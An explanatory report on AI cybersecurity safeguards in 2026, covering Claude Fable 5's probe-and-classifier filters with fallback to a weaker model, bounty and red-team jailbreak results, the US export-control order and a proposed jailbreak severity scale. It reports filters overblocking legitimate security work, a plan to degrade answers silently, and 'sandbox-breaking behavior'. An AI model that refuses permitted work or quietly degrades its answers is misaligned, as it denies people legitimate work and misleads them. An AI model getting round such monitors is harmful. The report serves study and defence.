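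A better criticism is that Anthropic prepared more for finding vulnerabilities than for fixing them. At launch it committed 25 times as much in model credits as in donations to open-source security groups. The credits could also be used to write patches, but not to pay maintainers to review them. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it did little to keep flaws secret. Anthropic says that public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others were finding the same flaws. However,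 the Firefox test showed that Mythos had a large advantage in exploiting flaws, and withholding the model kept that ability from attackers.

Another problem is that a private company decided who would get protection first, and it mostly chose organisations that were already large or important. Anthropic estimated in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be one in a thousand. HaystackID, a company that handles legal and security data, wrote that defenders outside the project face the same threats without having the tool.

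When access is scarce, it makes sense to choose partners by how many people an attack on them could hurt. A repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, including people at organisations that Anthropic would never have given access. But it doesn't help a small hospital whose weak point is its own custom software or a badly configured server.

Anthropic gradually widened access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a compromise from August, in which business customers could have a successor model scan their code but could not talk to it, so they had no way to ask for an exploit. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches. This doesn't help defenders who need to investigate a break-in.

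Cost also became less of a barrier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. But users still had to pass Anthropic's own vetting. At launch, the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work. In December, Anthropic was still deciding who qualified, and the US government was involved in some of the expansion.

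### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

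They had told the government first and consulted it about what to publish. On December 2, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to the new standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Saying so little in public caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and cryptocurrency prices plunged. But saying more could have helped attackers find the weaknesses before anyone had replaced the affected systems.

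The methods may also be hard to keep secret. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third company with a similar model might do the same, and the announcement gives it a reason to look. Keeping the methods private would also achieve little if customers could ask a model to work them out again. Both companies are therefore strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

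## Claude Fable 5: filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic began blocking some cybersecurity requests in real time with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had no such blocks. The blocks stopped fairly little in one of Anthropic's own tests, where an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%. Anthropic considered both models much less capable at cyber tasks than its Mythos models, so it gave them lighter safeguards.

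In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with much stricter filters that pass risky requests to Opus 4.8. The automated attacker got it to complete only 5% of the tasks. The filters also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and Anthropic has since reduced the number of cybersecurity blocks twice. Anthropic says the filters are still as hard to bypass.

### One model, two products

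Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 at the same price. They have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos, which has looser cyber safeguards, is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

The filters withhold a lot of cyber ability. On the Firefox test that Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%), compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable because the filters triggered consistently in every cyber evaluation and passed the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

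However, the filters did not always trigger immediately. In ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, they stopped 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so Fable had worked on most of these problems before the block. That work may have achieved little, since Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the filters blocked requests outright instead of passing them to a weaker model.

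An attacker also still gets some help from the weaker model. CyberScoop noted that Opus 4.8 has impressive, though not unique, dual-use abilities. The attackers in Anthropic's September report all used Opus or smaller Claude models. Fable's filters limit the added danger from a new, more capable model, but they don't reduce the danger from models already on sale.

### How a request passes through the filters

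A request to Fable goes through up to four steps:

1. As Fable processes the text, a linear probe checks the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds nothing suspicious, Fable answers normally. Otherwise the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful cyber use.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block.
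4. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers a blocked request, and a notice tells the user which model replied. Software that uses the API gets only a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has turned on fallback.

The API default matters for agents. An agent halfway through a long job may stop altogether if its developer hasn't planned for a block.

Anthropic originally planned not to tell users when a separate safeguard, against people using Fable to develop rival AI models, made the model's answers less effective. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company had apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible.

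Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large share |
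| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to a breach | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The company acknowledges that the high-risk category includes the daily work of security professionals, whose authorisation the filter can't check.

The blocks on harmless requests are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, and says Fable's was much larger than any earlier model's. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can do, since a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter reaches only requests that were probably harmless.

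### How Anthropic trains the filters

Fable's cyber filters follow a design that Anthropic first developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. It might allow chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a banned chemical. They used the rules to generate many artificial examples, altered some to resemble jailbreaks, and trained classifiers on the result. They also used a large pool of harmless conversations to keep false positives down. If the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain.

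The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. But it needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. It also checked questions and answers separately, although an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful when read with the question. A classifier that read both together more than halved successful jailbreaks, but increased the computing power needed by a further 50%.

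The probe made this affordable. As a language model processes text, it produces a large set of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. Researchers can record the activations for many harmful and harmless conversations, then find a weight for each one that best separates the two groups. The resulting linear probe calculates

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where each *a* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. A high score marks the conversation as suspicious. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to multiply and add, whereas a separate classifier has to read the whole conversation itself.

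*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons information out of a model. The probe was nearly as robust as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either alone.

Using the probe first also means that the classifier, which needs more computing power, runs less often. For example, a classifier that would add 35% to total computing if it read every conversation would add only 0.7% if the probe passed on one in 50. The probe can be oversensitive, because a mistaken flag leads only to a second check. Anthropic says its finished system uses roughly 1% extra computing power. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

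To build the cyber filters, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, varied them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and repeatedly added new attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. The cyber filters don't have the low refusal rate of the weapons filters, because security professionals routinely write exploits, while few people have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

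### The tests at launch

Anthropic tested the filters with realistic attack tasks, including exploiting software flaws and building ransomware. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would result from the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Some outside testers worked on these tasks, while others chose their own.

| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
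|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About five days adapting one jailbreak, five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
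| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single requests, and sometimes several steps of an attack |

The public bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, was the largest test, but it didn't use Fable. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier and a different probe trained on similar principles, because a probe has to fit the model it reads. The figures work out to an average of about 36 seconds per attempt, which suggests that many attempts were brief. Participants couldn't use heavily automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as real attackers might.

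The private bounty tested Fable itself, though with far fewer attempts. Participants found it so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying them by the hour to keep them interested.

The UK institute's result is the most worrying. Within hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They later got it to take several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it complete a long one. The institute was still testing when Fable went on sale. It also warned against using the time taken to compare the filters' strength with that of other companies' filters, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. The unnamed partner's perfect score is consistent with these results because it came from jailbreaks that were already public, and a filter can stop all of those but still fail against a new one designed for it.

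### What "no universal jailbreak" establishes

None of these testers found a universal jailbreak that worked for long attacks. This shows that finding one was hard for skilled people in the time they had, but one may still exist. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

A long run of failures does not rule out rare successes. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would still be a 14% chance that all 2,000 submissions to the private bounty failed. Someone who then made another 2,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, and could reuse any universal jailbreak they found until Anthropic noticed. Real attempts are not independent because people learn from their failures, so persistent attackers are more dangerous than this calculation implies.

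Many attackers also don't need a universal jailbreak, because a method that works for exploiting one flaw is enough for them. Trajectory Labs found such a method for Firefox. Finding it took skilled people days, which would deter many criminals but not a state intelligence agency. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described such safeguards as "speed bumps rather than barricades" in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

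Anthropic set itself a similar standard, expecting the filters to hold for several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. This approach therefore depends on the filters delaying attackers and on monitoring that is good enough to catch jailbreaks in that time.

Soon after launch, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only publicly available information. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous material. This finding is reassuring to the extent that the review could have detected a bypass.

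### What the filters cost users

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions at launch fell back to the weaker model. This is not a false positive rate because, as The Hacker News pointed out, it includes justified blocks. The figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity.

The fallback rate differs widely between users, so an overall rate below 5% is compatible with a model that is close to useless for some professionals. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 sessions involve a fallback, and 1,000 of those are real misuse. The other 4,000 are legitimate, so the filters disrupt about 4% of legitimate sessions. But if 6,000 of the 100,000 sessions are legitimate security work, and they include 3,000 of the 4,000 disrupted sessions, the filters disrupt half of all legitimate security work.

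Some early complaints were that harmless requests triggered the safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", SC Media reports. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend to block that kind of request. Its measure therefore leaves out some legitimate work, such as requests from authorised penetration testers that Anthropic meant to block.

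Anthropic accepted these costs to release the model sooner. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time. The blogger thezvi defended the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic was never going to release Mythos to everyone, so without the fallbacks users would in practice have gotten Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time.

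This is a good answer for most users, who got a better model for 95% of their sessions and could still choose Opus for the rest. It is less convincing for security teams, because attackers may eventually get a similar model without such filters. How well defenders can respond would then depend on whether they have access to Mythos or something like it.

### The 30-day retention rule

Anthropic's plan to catch jailbreaks before they spread depends on the 30-day data retention rule it introduced with Fable 5. The rule also covers business customers who reach the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic said the records would help it identify new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases", and not to train models on it.

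*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, pointed out that business customers with zero-retention contracts could avoid data retention only by using a different model. Even if a company avoided Fable, one of its suppliers might send the company's data to it. Maor warned that organisations in regulated industries needed to check whether the retention rule was compatible with their legal obligations.

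The records are also a risk, since they may contain a customer's unreleased code or details of flaws it has not yet fixed. A 30-day limit reduces how much a thief could steal or a court could demand. Forrester also saw a possible route to government access, but on weak evidence. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on advanced AI, yet it describes that order as a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release, not customers' conversations.

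Keeping records for 30 days reduces users' privacy, but it lets investigators go back and find out who else used a newly discovered jailbreak. That period may still be too short to catch a patient attacker. GTG-1002's known activity would have fitted within it, but if an attacker spread the same work over three months, investigators would have records of at most a third of it at any time.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in the customer's own storage, is meant to solve the privacy problem. In the meantime, Anthropic lets some verified security customers keep their zero-retention agreements even when they use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may therefore have the fewest records of some of the customers with the loosest safeguards. This arrangement makes sense if the vetting is reliable, but a key stolen from one of these customers would be especially valuable to an attacker.

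### Fewer blocks from July to November

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after launch. When Fable returned on July 1, it had an additional classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic made its first large cut in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.1 in September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change in blocking |
|---|---|---|
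| April | Opus 4.7 | Anthropic starts blocking individual cyber requests |
| June | Fable 5 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, across all topics |
| July | Fable 5, after its return | More blocks on harmless coding |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If both 60% cuts applied to the same user, 16% of the original blocks would remain. This is a rough estimate at best, because the first cut applied only to some users and the two figures may not measure the same thing.

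Anthropic had commercial reasons to make these changes. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) quotes a founder whose customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks on all topics fell by about 55% for Fable 5.2 in early tests, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

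Whether that is plausible depends on how the company reduced the blocks. It could permit a kind of request that it used to forbid, which would not necessarily weaken the remaining filters. It could train a more accurate classifier, which would help legitimate users without helping attackers. Or it could require stronger evidence before blocking, which would let more harmful requests through. The number of blocks could also fall because security professionals had moved to Mythos or given up asking.

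Fable 5.1 involved at least the first of these. It lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still blocks searches in compiled software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often don't. Fable 5.1 also blocked defensive coding, such as fixing known flaws, less often. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so the latest reduction did not come from permitting those.

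The published tests of Fable 5.1 are the baseline for the newer claim. Anthropic's automated attacker had about as much success against it as against Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although in four sessions it obtained one with help from a weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information for two of 200 risky questions, both dual-use.

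These results show that Anthropic could cut blocks substantially once without an obvious loss of robustness. They make the claim about Fable 5.2 more believable but can't confirm it, because each reduction moves the boundary again and may shrink the safety margin. Anthropic had argued that a wide margin made it more confident of catching harmful requests. To give the same protection with a narrower margin, the classifier has to be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

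Testing this would require running the same attacks on both versions, with enough attempts to detect a modest change. If five of 100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and eight of 100 against Fable 5.2, the difference could easily be chance, though a real increase of that size would mean 60% more successful attacks. Requests that are easy to flag would not help much, since Fable 5.1's classifiers already flagged essentially all the harmful requests in Anthropic's coverage test. The most informative requests would be the borderline ones that Fable 5.1 blocked and Fable 5.2 answers, with people outside the company grading how much the answers would help an attacker.

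## The US export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The US government had never explicitly limited the release of an advanced AI model until this order. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was, largely because they disagreed about how good a safeguard has to be.

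### From launch to return

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that nobody objected.

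Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

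| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 11 | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
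| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order relied on the concept of a "deemed export", in which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to users in allied countries. In practice it also cut off Americans, including the Project Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

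### Why the government acted

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards that separate Fable from the full abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic fixed the problem.

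A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused a fix. Both accounts could be largely true if Anthropic was willing to discuss a fix but not to take the model down in the meantime. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

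The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, so the Fable bypass doesn't fully explain it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second concern, that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this concern when they discussed the bypass.

Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding may have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

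Others suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", which raised questions about whether security was the real reason. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

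### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said the company had seen no harmful result from it. After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce it too, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

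Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make Fable worse at repairing software. She also pointed out that US export controls can't restrict foreign models with similar abilities.

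Moussouris had seen export controls hurt defenders before. In 2013, an international agreement on "intrusion software" was worded so broadly that it accidentally covered the information defenders share when they report flaws or respond to a breach. She was part of the US group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter shows how much they valued the models but is weak evidence about the bypass.

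Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have produced. According to Moussouris, the software in Amazon's test contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Such a test can't show whether the same method would help someone find difficult, unknown flaws, the ability that sets Mythos apart. The public evidence also doesn't support Fox Business's report that the bypass opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

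Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers considered Fable well protected overall, though strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

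### Two ways to judge a safeguard

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. Anthropic instead judged safeguards by how much extra harm a bypass allows.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter test. A bypass shows that the safeguards have a gap, and attackers may be able to widen it. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had already widened one in Fable, moving from single answers to several steps of an attack. Confirming that a bypass exists is also much quicker than measuring what it would add to a real attack. If the company measures this itself, it has a commercial interest in finding that the bypass adds little.

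But no current model would pass. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and the government issued no such order against OpenAI. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. That reasoning depends on how much harm a model could do, so officials needed to know whether Amazon's method gave access to abilities that only Mythos had.

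Judging a bypass by the extra harm it enables also has a weakness, because the result depends on what other companies allow. If several similar models all have poor safeguards, each company can truthfully say that a bypass of its own model adds no harm, and none has much reason to improve its safeguards.

A third measure is what a bypass costs the attacker, which doesn't depend on other companies' safeguards. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each been broken for under $300, while those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held. But the cost doesn't show how much an attacker would gain. A model that can do little harm may not need safeguards that are expensive to bypass, while a state might pay a large sum to misuse a model like Mythos.

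### What changed before Fable returned

Anthropic trained an additional classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist others.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected to the extra false positives in coding and debugging, tasks she called "the daily work of defense". She wrote that most of the organisations affected would never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other US companies to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders.

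The new classifier probably improved security only slightly, and may have done more to settle the dispute than to stop attackers. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, so a user could get much the same answer unless that model's own filters intervened.

Anthropic's commitments to the government may matter more in the long run. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order after the company agreed to three things:

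- look for security risks and address them;
- work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. Early testing would let officials raise a problem like Amazon's before millions of people depended on the model. Anthropic said it would also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

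The executive order's process is still formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it now risks an order like the one Anthropic received. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

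Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates findings as informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on four criteria.

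| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
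| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been rated higher than CJS-0. A jailbreak with the same result would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

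The rule about zero capability gain builds Anthropic's position in the June dispute into the scale. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would score zero on this criterion and start at CJS-0, however easy it was to use. Under the same rule, a jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone becoming safer, because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

Adding the scores can also understate the severity of a rare jailbreak. For example, a method that exposes a critical flaw in software used by millions of people would score low on breadth and discoverability if it worked only once and only one person knew about it. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the level when a single result is dangerous enough. This is sensible, but it allows the kind of disagreement that the scale is meant to settle.

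The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had already proposed different criteria while Fable was offline. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends judging a jailbreak by how universal it is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, how many people can use it, and its "depth". Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, although it was important in the UK institute's tests of Fable.

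CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models. Anthropic made this comparison in June, but CAISI and the NSA would have less stake in the result.

The idea of a common scale has since gained support. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating in November, covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The article compares the rating to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Backing from an industry body makes companies more likely to use the same terms, but they would still have to show that they give the same jailbreak the same rating.

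Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that security teams need a common measure for any problem they can never fully solve, to decide what to fix first. But developers can only rate jailbreaks they hear about, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that outside researchers often have no way to report one. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable jailbreaks when the model returned.

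### Powers to block a model

Lawyers doubted that export law allowed the June order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The department also treated using a model as receiving the technology behind it, even though users see the model's answers and not its parameters. It had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

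The government could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this with its models. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports already exempt compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government withdrew it.

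Members of Congress objected to the process as well. In a letter of June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said the order appeared to be "a significant new application of export control authorities" with consequences for the whole industry. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

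Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported its proposal two days before the order. The company objected in June that such a power should come from a law with a transparent and fair process, based on technical facts.

In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. Developers would then know the standard in advance, instead of learning it after someone found a bypass.

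The hazard levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. In June, Anthropic had also called for strong regulation that applies equally to every developer of advanced models. Without such a law, the government has to rely on voluntary cooperation under the June executive order and on export powers that a court could rule it lacks.

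## Verified access for security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic now check the identity of some users because penetration testers and criminals can send the same requests. Both companies answer requests from approved security professionals that they would block from anyone else. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and has since released four models for approved users. Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program in October. An identity check gives a provider information that no filter can get from a request, but it can't show whether each piece of work is authorised, and it gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

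### One request at different levels of access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request, one that could come from a developer or an attacker.

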